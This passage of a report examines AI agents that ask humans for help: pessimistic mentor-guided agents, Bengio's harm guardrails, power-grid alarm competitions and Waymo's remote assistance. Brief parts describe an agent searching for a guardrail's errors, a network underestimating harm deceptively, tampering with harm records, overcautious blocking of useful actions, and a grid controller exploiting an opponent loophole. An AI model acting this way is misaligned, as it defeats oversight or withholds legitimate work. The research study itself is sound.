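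Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For each such event, the agent considers a world that is identical to the true one until the event occurs, after which all rewards are zero. No evidence can rule this world out before the event happens. If β is high enough to keep it among the models considered, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

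1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the prior of the true world and c is the prior of the altered world divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a β of 0.9999 gives at least 90%, but a β of 0.999 gives no guarantee. The theorem requires the event to be simple enough for the agent's world models to detect, and it does not stop the mentor from causing it.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to detect and avoid states they could not get out of alone, such as when they had pushed an object off a table, and to call for help if they entered one. Their method needed fewer interventions than existing methods. But calling for help after a mistake is too late if nobody can repair the damage.

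*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that must make any request for a mentor's help before they act. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, because a single failure ruins the whole attempt. The goal is for this overall chance to approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero.

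Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a share of steps approaching zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. To prove this, they divided the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action that reveals nothing about the others. The agent can ask about only a small share of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of catastrophe, and over enough steps these risks make one almost certain.

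The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The other main assumption, which they call local generalisation, is that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

loss of safety from copying the earlier action ≤ L × distance between the two situations,

where L is a constant. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, which keeps the number of mistakes small. Before it carries out an action, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if even this one is too far away. Any remaining mistake is then likely to be a cheap one. The test considers both the situation and the decision, since an action may have a precedent in a certain kind of situation while another action has none.

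Under these assumptions, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where the agent must also earn rewards, cannot undo some errors and never gets a fresh start. The average amount by which the agent's reward falls short of the mentor's also approaches zero.

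However, the share of requests falls very slowly. The 2025 algorithm also asks at random, even in familiar situations, to keep learning. If n numbers describe each situation, it makes these random requests on a T^(−1/(2n + 2)) share of steps.

| Numbers describing a situation | Random requests, 1 million steps | Random requests, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
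| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With ten numbers, the random requests alone would take 10²² steps to fall to 10%, and the agent also makes requests in unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent existing data at the start so that it does not have to learn everything by asking. The algorithm also needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues showed that existing detectors are far from perfect.

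### If the true theory is missing

The results that use posteriors assume that the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which it is not. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After ten more heads than tails, the odds are 58 to 1 for the first theory. A later run of tails will reverse them, and the posterior will keep swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. If an action had a small chance of causing harm under one theory and a large chance under the other, the cautious rule could keep switching between allowing and blocking it.

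They reply that, with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories whose predictions come closest to the truth. This is only partly reassuring, because the theory that best predicts ordinary observations may be wrong about the rare action that causes harm.

Adding more theories makes the list more likely to include the true one, but it usually gives the true theory a smaller prior. With a million equally probable theories, 95% assurance requires an α below one in 20 million. The rule would then keep almost any theory that the data had not all but ruled out, and a single theory that predicted harm would be enough to block an action. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which should give the true theory more weight. Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial theories that explain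 only what matters for one decision, but they leave this as an open problem.

### Estimated posteriors and the 2026 predictor

With 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate every posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describe their experiments as toy settings for this reason. A realistic world model has far too many possible versions to list, so they propose training a neural network to estimate the posteriors and search for the cautious theory. They note that finding the set of retained theories is much harder than estimating the posterior alone. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimates. If a guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous action in 1,000, an agent that searches through many thousands of actions may well find one that gets through.

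*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this proposal further. Its "Scientist AI" is a neural network trained to estimate the posterior probability of any statement, including the statement that an action will cause a certain harm. The training data distinguish facts from claims, so that the network does not treat "someone wrote X" as equivalent to "X is true". The developers never reward the network for what happens after it answers.

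The guardrail in this design compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds of harm from abstaining. Using the average from the earlier example, the estimated probability of harm from acting is 0.063. If abstaining has a 1% chance of harm, acting multiplies the odds of harm by about 6.7. If abstaining has a 5% chance, acting multiplies them by only 1.3. A limit of 5 on this ratio would block the action in the first case and allow it in the second. The comparison matters when doing nothing is also dangerous, as it was for the water utility with an empty tank. When the guardrail withholds an answer, it can trigger a safe fallback.

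By the main theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most R × C. A network is dangerous if it would let serious harm through by underestimating that harm in many answers that fit together. R is the largest share of dangerous networks among untrained ones at any level of the training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers are small but does not prove it. It also gives no finished algorithm for separating facts from claims.

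This theorem addresses guardrail behaviour that looks like deliberate deception. Bengio and colleagues exclude ordinary errors caused by too little data or computing power, and they leave open whether the posterior captures the relevant dangers. They would handle estimation errors with safety margins and by abstaining when uncertainty is large. *ProbGuard*'s tests showed that frequent abstention can have serious drawbacks.

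*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the more basic objection that if a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the AI system it checks, there is no clear reason to use the untrusted system at all. The objection is weaker when checking a plan takes less ability or computing power than devising one, but that may not be true of long plans with subtle effects. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI guardrail as one of several layers of protection, alongside independent verification and controls on what the agent can do.

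### Useful actions that stay blocked

A cautious guardrail can prevent the agent from gathering the evidence that would show an action to be safe. In the three-theory example, suppose A is true and someone carries out the action three times without harm. Under theory B, this had only a 12.5% chance, so B's product would fall below A's. A would then be the cautious theory, and the rule would allow the action because A's probability of harm is 0.01. But the rule blocks the action from the start, so the agent never runs these trials, and theory B may remain plausible indefinitely.

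Bengio and colleagues list this as their first open problem. Some simple theories may treat a harmless action as harmful however much data the system collects, and there is no bound yet on how much useful work the agent would lose. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. In the example, three safe demonstrations would be enough, but the mentor would first need good reason to believe that A was true.

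*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any automatic guardrail for arbitrary programs must either miss some dangerous programs or block some safe ones, if what makes a program dangerous is its behaviour. A finite blacklist always misses some dangerous programs. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some safe ones, but the theorem does not establish how many.

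### Deciding what counts as harm

Bengio and colleagues treat harm as a yes-or-no variable and leave its definition to others. Developers do not have to write down an exact rule, but they need data that carries information about harm. They could state the safety requirement in ordinary language and give each possible interpretation a probability, so that the guardrail can account for the more cautious ones.

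People disagree about the concept of harm as well as the wording. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes causal accounts, on which a decision harms someone if it causes the harm, from counterfactual accounts, on which it harms someone who would have been better off without it. Suppose an AI system orders a drug that injures a patient, and a doctor would have ordered the same drug a minute later. The order caused the injury, but the patient would have been no better off without it. The 2026 guardrail is closer to the counterfactual account, because it measures the risk of acting against the risk of abstaining.

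Another difficulty is that a system learns about harm through records. One theory may say that a variable means "harm occurred", and another that it means "someone recorded harm". The two theories make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. An agent that tampered with the records could then appear safe under the second theory. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories, and if the first treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

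Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no definition of harm, because it avoids unprecedented events of every kind. This protects against disasters that nobody thought to describe, but the theorem also applies to good events. If no one had ever cured a disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the first cure to its mentor.

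## A power-grid agent with a limited number of alarms

Cohen and Hutter's agent can ask its mentor for help as often as it needs to. Operators in a grid control room have other work, so an agent that assists them has to choose when to interrupt. In 2021 the French grid operator RTE and researchers from several other institutions ran a competition with 100 participants, in which each alarm used up part of a limited budget of the operator's attention. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and the results.

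### The grid and its opponent

The agents ran a simulated grid in week-long scenarios, in steps of five minutes. The grid had 36 substations and 59 lines, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If a line carries more power than its limit for about 15 minutes, it disconnects automatically. Its power then flows through other lines, which may overload in turn. A scenario ended in a blackout as soon as any consumer lost supply.

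To prevent this, an agent could switch lines on or off, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change the output of power plants. Switching was cheap and changing output was expensive. The agent had more than 70,000 possible switching actions and could simulate an action before taking it, but it could not predict with certainty which line would fail next. A program called the opponent disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, at random times, for two to eight hours. It was more likely to pick heavily loaded lines.

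At any step, the agent could also raise an alarm for one of three areas of the grid. An alarm means that the agent doubts whether it can keep the grid running, whereas the monitors in earlier sections mostly flag a single decision. The agent continues to act after raising an alarm, so the alarm takes up the operator's attention but does not interrupt the power supply.

### What an alarm costs

The attention budget b changes at each step as follows:

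- b falls by 1 if the agent raises an alarm.
- Otherwise b rises by 1.5/288, up to a maximum of 3.

A day has 288 steps, so the budget regrows by 1.5 a day. The agent can raise an alarm only if it has enough budget left. With a full budget, it can raise three alarms in a row, but then it has to wait 16 hours to raise another.

An alarm counted as valid only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an operator with less time could not study the problem, and that an earlier alarm would be too unspecific. They set the ideal at 35 minutes. A valid alarm m minutes before the blackout scored

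100 × [1 − ((m − 35)/25)²] × F,

where F is 1 if the agent named the right area and about 0.67 if it did not. The paper prints this formula without the square, but the scores it lists for individual alarms fit only the squared version. An alarm 45 minutes ahead therefore scored 84 points for the right area and 56 for a wrong one. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, and a completed week scored 100 however many alarms the agent had sent. The average alarm score made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

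False alarms did not lose points directly. They did harm only by using up budget that the agent might need for a later alarm. A false alarm matters little when the budget is full, because the agent can still raise two more. When the budget is just above 1, a false alarm can leave the agent unable to raise another for most of a day. A sensible agent would therefore require stronger evidence as its budget falls, much as the method of Saketos and colleagues escalates fewer cases when the queue is long. The difference is that a request in a live service can wait in a queue, while an alarm that exceeds the agent's budget is never raised.

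Suppose an agent raises an alarm at every overload and starts the day with a full budget.

| Time | Event | Budget before | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Overload, alarm, agent fixes it | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 08:00 | Overload, alarm, agent fixes it | 2.13 | 1.13 |
| 10:00 | Overload, alarm, agent fixes it | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 18:00 | Serious overload, no alarm possible | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 18:35 | Blackout | 0.79 | – |

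The budget would not have reached 1 until 22:00, so the agent scores −200. If it had first checked whether it could fix the 10:00 overload itself, it would have had a budget of 1.75 at 18:00, and an alarm for the right area would have scored 100. The third false alarm lowered the agent's score in this scenario by 300 points. Averaged over 24 scenarios and weighted at 30%, that is 3.75 points of the final score, compared with the 0.82 points that separated second and third place in the competition.

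### What the two best agents did

The two best agents, entered as Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, completed the same number of weeks but used their alarms differently.

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with a budget below 1 | 1.5% | 10% |
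| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Final score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

Xd_silly used a neural network to predict how actions would affect the load on each line. It searched for sequences of up to four actions and simulated the most promising ones. The agent sent an alarm about an overload only if it found no sequence that would relieve the overload. After an alarm, it waited at least three steps before sending another.

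SupremaciaChina chose from a prepared list of effective actions, using rules and simulation, but did not plan several steps ahead. Its alarm rules checked whether there was an overload, whether any lines were off and whether at least five steps had passed since the last alarm. A learned model also estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, and the agent could send one when the estimate exceeded 70%. Adding this model to the rules improved the alarm score by a few points in validation tests.

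Both agents sent at most about half as many alarms as the budget could sustain. They could still run out because overloads tend to come close together. In one January scenario, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, then used up its budget and made a long series of switches that did not help. Xd_silly got through the same evening with four actions and kept the grid running almost to the end of the week. It then had enough budget left to give 20 minutes' warning of its own blackout.

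Most of the missed warnings instead came from raising the alarm too late. Between them, the two agents had seven blackouts without a valid alarm. In six of these they did raise an alarm, but only 10 minutes ahead, often just after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line. In a February scenario, both agents raised an alarm at the same step. SupremaciaChina's grid lasted another 15 minutes and Xd_silly's lasted 10, so SupremaciaChina scored 24 points and Xd_silly scored −200. A score that depends so heavily on five minutes is a noisy measure of foresight, especially with only eight blackouts per agent.

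The alarms also rarely identified the right area. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms did, whereas random guesses among three areas would have been right about three times. Most alarms were not followed by a blackout. If the daily averages hold for the whole simulated period, Xd_silly sent about 17 alarms for each blackout it warned of in time, and SupremaciaChina sent about 26. Some of the alarms without a blackout may have pointed to real dangers that the agent then averted. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

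### Why a better agent's failures are harder to foresee

Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules on two other agents, one that did nothing and one that used simulation to choose corrective actions. Neither agent completed any of the 24 scenarios, so each scenario ended in a blackout that the rules could have predicted.

| Alarm rule | Valid alarms, agent that does nothing | Valid alarms, agent that acts |
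|---|---|---|
| Alarm if a line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Also alarm if simulating the loss of an attackable line predicts a severe overload | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The second rule accounts for attacks before they happen, which helps with sudden blackouts. It helped the passive agent much more than the active one.

Suppose 100 overloads occur while a line is out, and 90 of them would cause a blackout if nobody acted. If the agent does nothing, an alarm at every overload correctly predicts a blackout 90% of the time. An agent that fixes 80 of those 90 runs the grid much better, but the same alarm is now correct only 10% of the time, and the false alarms use up the alarm budget. The ten remaining blackouts are also the hardest to predict, because they are the cases where the agent's simulations did not lead to a solution. An alarm rule that uses the same simulations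 may well fail in the same cases.

Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, found signs of this difference in about 40,000 failures by three agents on a larger simulated grid. One agent did nothing, and 56% of its failures belonged to a group with obvious warning signs. One step before failure, this group had almost four lines disconnected on average, and the most heavily loaded line was at 143% of its limit. The largest group overall, with 39% of failures, had many rearranged substations, so it must have come mainly from the agents that acted. It had fewer than one line disconnected on average, and the most heavily loaded line was at only 103%.

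A learned model can use subtler signs. Lehna and colleagues trained one to predict whether a grid would survive or fail within 5, 15 or 25 minutes, and it distinguished survival from failure with 87% accuracy. But half of their examples came from runs that were about to fail. If only 1% of tense moments led to a blackout, and the model were right 87% of the time both when a blackout followed and when it didn't, about 6% of its alarms would be correct. An agent limited to three alarms could not send one every time the model predicted failure.

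### What the simulation leaves out

The competition had no operators to receive the alarms, and the blackout went ahead whether or not the agent had given a warning. The alarm score therefore measures timing and location, but not whether a person could have understood the problem and prevented the blackout in 35 minutes.

Marot and colleagues also assumed the size of the budget rather than measuring how many alarms an operator can handle. Each alarm used the same amount of the budget whether it was right or wrong, although operators would probably lose patience faster after false ones, as Axelsson expected of security officers. The budget also did not account for an operator's other work. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes more frequent congestion, narrower safety margins and rising demands for information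 spread over several systems. On a difficult day, an operator might have no attention to spare even when the budget is full.

Blackouts were also unrealistically common, at one in every three test weeks for the best agents. Real operators normally keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single component. If an agent on such a grid still sent 0.63 alarms a day, nearly all of them would be false.

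### Warnings about a line that might fail

The 2023 competition changed what an agent had to predict. According to Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), agents raised an alert if they might be unable to cope with the loss of a line in the next hour, so an ideal agent would never need to send one. The new task is more reasonable because the agent only has to judge what it could do after a random attack, without guessing when the attack will happen.

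Artelys, a company that entered the competition, published the top three scores.

| | Operation | Renewable energy | Alerts | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 | 64.96 |
| Second | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 | 64.11 |
| Third | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 |

These figures fit weights of 60% for operation, 15% for renewable energy and 25% for alerts. The runner-up was better at running the grid and using renewable energy, so Artelys finished ahead only because of its alerts. The 2025 survey instead ranks the Artelys agent second in 2023, behind one from La Javaness. Artelys does not report how many of its alerts were false.

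### AI4REALNET and the 2026 results

Since October 2023, RTE, TenneT (the Dutch grid operator) and research institutes have worked on AI assistants in AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic that runs until March 2027. The AI4RealNet 2026 challenge used a grid of 118 substations with 22 attackable lines. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) reports that its controller completed 189 of 208 final test scenarios (91%) without a learned decision rule. The best agents of 2021 completed 67%, but on a different grid with different rules.

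Part of the 2026 result came from a loophole. The opponent cancelled an attack if any attackable line in the same region was already off, so the controller deliberately kept one line off in each region. In 764 local scenarios, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the weakened grid.

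Alarms did not count toward the 2026 score, which gave 80% to operation and 20% to low-carbon energy, so the results do not show whether a controller this capable could have warned anyone of its 19 failures. One of the group's experiments suggests that this would be difficult. The group trained models to predict whether the grid would survive the loss of a line over the next 3 to 17 hours, and used them to rank possible actions. When one action led to survival and another did not, the models ranked the first higher only 57% to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

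Other parts of AI4REALNET still work on warnings. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) presents the project's open-source platform, which includes alarm functions and a tool that predicts when an agent will fail. The tool, described in AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure*, runs on the grid from the 2021 competition. It forecasts supply and demand an hour ahead, then simulates the loss of each critical line. A classifier estimates whether the agent could handle the loss, using the state of the grid, the uncertainty of the forecast and a measure of how unfamiliar the situation is to the agent. The tool thus combines the conditional alerts of 2023 with a detector for out-of-distribution inputs.

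Language models then turn the classifier's predictions into short rules, and a program translates these into English for operators. One rule predicts failure after the loss of a certain line if the most heavily loaded line is at 82% or more of its limit. The English version could help an operator check a warning quickly, but only if the translation is right. In one of the documentation's examples, the rule requires an uncertainty of at least 0.79, but the English sentence has "<= 0.79", the opposite condition. In a live test mode, the tool shows a warning only if a simulation of the outage also predicts failure. This should remove some false alarms, but the documentation gives no overall rate of false alarms or missed failures.

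Bessa planned to integrate the components at RTE in April 2026. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. It reports no measurement of how many alarms an operator can handle, so the 2021 figure of 1.5 a day remains an assumption.

Control rooms have so far been more cautious in introducing AI than the competitions. TenneT's GridOptions tool recommends ways to relieve congestion but leaves every decision to the operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes such tools as still at an early stage. Because the operator reviews every recommendation before it is carried out, a limit on the number of alarms would matter only once an agent could act on the grid alone.

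## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for confirmation

No operator received the alarms in the grid competition, whereas Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs people to answer requests from its cars. One evening in December 2025, the cars sent more requests than these employees could answer in time.

Companies call this service remote assistance. Remote staff give the vehicle information or advice, and its software alone decides how to carry it out. The trucking company Aurora led work on this definition, as Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*. The definition excludes remote driving, in which a person controls the steering and brakes.

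### When a car asks and who decides

Waymo described its remote assistance service in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. A car sends a request for help in an ambiguous situation where more context may be useful, even if it could confidently proceed. The staff do not watch the cars. Each request goes to an available assistant trained for that type of question, who usually handles it in seconds and then returns to a shared pool. Some requests are simple checks, such as whether the car is clean or occupied. For others, the assistant suggests a path around an obstacle.

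According to the companies' letters to Markey, Zoox's assistants see what the car detects and what it plans to do. Motional's see the car's surroundings through its outside cameras and sensors, and the car's proposed plan. Motional's assistants can approve the plan or suggest another, similar to how the water utility's operator handled a flagged command.

A Waymo car stays in control of the driving, so it uses a remote assistant's answer as evidence and can reject the advice. In one of the company's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant replies.

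According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. About half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The 70 included a team that handles collisions and talks to the police, so fewer were free for ordinary questions.

Waymo has not published what triggers its cars' requests for confirmation. The cars might compare a probability with a threshold, follow fixed rules, or do both. Waymo's experience is therefore evidence about escalation, but it does not show how well any particular probabilistic model works.

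### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog and added to the congestion.

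Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark signals, which cars cross without notable problems |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and begins to clear the streets |
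| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to collect the other vehicles. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, that would be only about 23 long stops per 100 crossings. The cars could handle most dark signals, but those that waited were enough to block streets.

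The waiting cars also got in the way of emergency services. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A city supervisor said state law requires an answer within 30 seconds. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the people best placed to report a blocked street could not get through.

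Some experts first suspected that the power cut had broken the cars' mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's later account suggests that the number of requests was the cause instead. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, reached a similar conclusion within days. In comments published by Fortune, he called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

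Waymo told the city that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company had been too optimistic about when power would return. Suspending the service at noon would have stopped rides for five hours when, by Waymo's account, the cars were coping. Koopman's criticism is stronger for the 55 minutes after 5 p.m., when the requests showed that the staff were falling behind.

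### Why linked requests overwhelm the staff

An example shows how quickly this can happen. Its figures are invented, except for the 70 assistants. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. If the cars normally send 100 a minute, the staff are busy about 71% of the time. As long as the cars ask independently of one another, the number of requests typically varies by about ten from one minute to the next, and exceeds 140 in fewer than one minute in 10,000.

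During a power cut, the requests are no longer independent, because every car in the area meets the same difficulty. If they rise to 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 vehicles are waiting. The last will wait more than four minutes for an answer. If requests then fall to 100 a minute, the staff need another 15 minutes to clear the queue. The queue would actually grow more slowly as it got longer, since waiting cars don't reach new signals, but by then much of the fleet would be stopped.

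Averages don't show this risk. If requests doubled from 100 to 200 a minute for one hour a year, the yearly total of about 53 million would rise by only 6,000, or 0.01%. A low average rate of false alarms also doesn't guarantee that they will arrive one at a time. Waymo's letter describes staffing plans based on request rates by city and time of day, and says the company expects staffing to change as the cars send fewer requests per mile. A company that cuts its staff in line with the average may have enough people for ordinary days, but it has fewer to answer when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once.

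Two features of the power cut probably made the backlog worse. Waymo's cars normally resolve most questions themselves before staff reply, but at the dark signals they were designed to wait for an answer, so fewer requests would have left the queue without one. The cars also blocked one another. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately. He also suspects that robotaxi companies manage their queues poorly, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

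The table compares some responses to the invented surge of 200 requests a minute.

| Response | Vehicles waiting after ten minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| 15 more assistants from the start | 300 |
| 30 more assistants from the start | 0 |
| Cars ask half as often from minute 8 | 400 |
| Cars ask half as often from minute 3 | 0 |

With 30 more assistants, half of the 100 people on duty would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests costs less than adding staff, but it works well only if the company reacts within minutes.

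### Making the cars ask less often

The changes in Waymo's filing include an alert that warns the company of a sudden increase in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as having a power cut. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, explains that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact a remote assistant at a dark signal.

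This changes the information the car has about its situation. On an ordinary day a dark traffic signal is improbable, so it is reasonable to have someone check it. In an area without power, almost every signal is dark. Once the car has this information, a dark signal is no longer surprising and the request adds little. The Utrecht monitor similarly takes the context as input before it calculates any probabilities. Waymo's staff also save a lot of work by marking the region once instead of answering the same question hundreds of times.

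The drawback is that nobody checks each crossing any more, and an assistant might have noticed a police officer directing traffic. Waymo has not published how often assistants' answers prevented mistakes at dark signals, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety the old checks provided. The company introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can manage without most of them.

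Zoox instead monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. The grid competition limited alarms with a fixed budget, whereas Zoox adjusts the number of cars sending requests to the staff available. Holding cars back means that some customers have to wait or find another ride, but it also keeps those cars from blocking junctions.

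### When stopping is an unsafe fallback

Whether stopping is a safe fallback depends on where the car stops and for how long, even though a stopped car is unlikely to hit anything. Smith argues that the industry needs a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop. Engineers grade self-driving systems by how much they depend on people. At level 4 a system must reach a safe state by itself, while at level 3 a person has to be ready to take over. Smith thinks level 3 may be the more appropriate grade for a car that waits for help in an active lane where a human driver would not.

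Waymo designed its cars to find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the staff. At the dark signals, however, some cars stayed at the junction until somebody answered. Aurora's trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if an assistant does not respond, whatever the reason. A time limit like this would cover both a broken connection and a long queue, but it would not always help in a city, where a car at a crowded junction may have nowhere to pull over.

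The harm from waiting also grows with the number of cars that wait, since five cars stopped at the same junction can block it. Each car should therefore need a stronger reason to ask when many others are already waiting, as under the queueing rule of Saketos and colleagues. Their penalty covers only the time that questions spend in the queue, but a robotaxi company would also have to count delays to other traffic, such as an ambulance behind the car.

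Koopman worried about an earthquake, in which thousands of robotaxis might stop at once. A power cut can leave the mobile network working, but an earthquake could damage both the network and the roads. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, rejected the idea that the December event was too unusual to plan for, since California often loses power. She also argued that the event showed that remote operations need regulation, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

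### The wrong answer in Austin

Three weeks after the power cut, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, requested help when the right action was to wait. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the case in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped in this situation. The Waymo car, which had no passengers, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the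 Waymo car did, and there were no crashes.

The car had stopped correctly and asked the right question, and it would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was until the bus moved off. The wrong answer from remote staff turned a correct decision into an error. Reviewer mistakes of this kind doubled the review threshold in the water utility's example. Experiments are needed to measure how often people make them, but this case shows that a single wrong answer can lead a car to break the law.

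The car's authority to reject advice did not prevent the error. That authority is most useful when the car has its own evidence of danger, such as a cyclist in the suggested path, and less useful when the car is asking about something it is unsure of.

A system could still avoid treating an answer as certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car thinks there is a 70% chance that the bus's signals are active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives

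P(active | "No") = 0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%.

If the car may proceed only when this probability is below 1%, it keeps waiting and asks a second person. A second "No" lowers the probability to about 0.1% if the two people's mistakes are independent. If both see the same unclear picture, they may make the same mistake, so the second answer lowers the probability much less. Waymo has not published how much weight its cars give to an answer.

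Earlier violations had a different cause. Waymo's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on after their software determined that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The behaviour appeared after a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the case in January. A fix to the car's own reasoning may not help when a person gives it wrong information.

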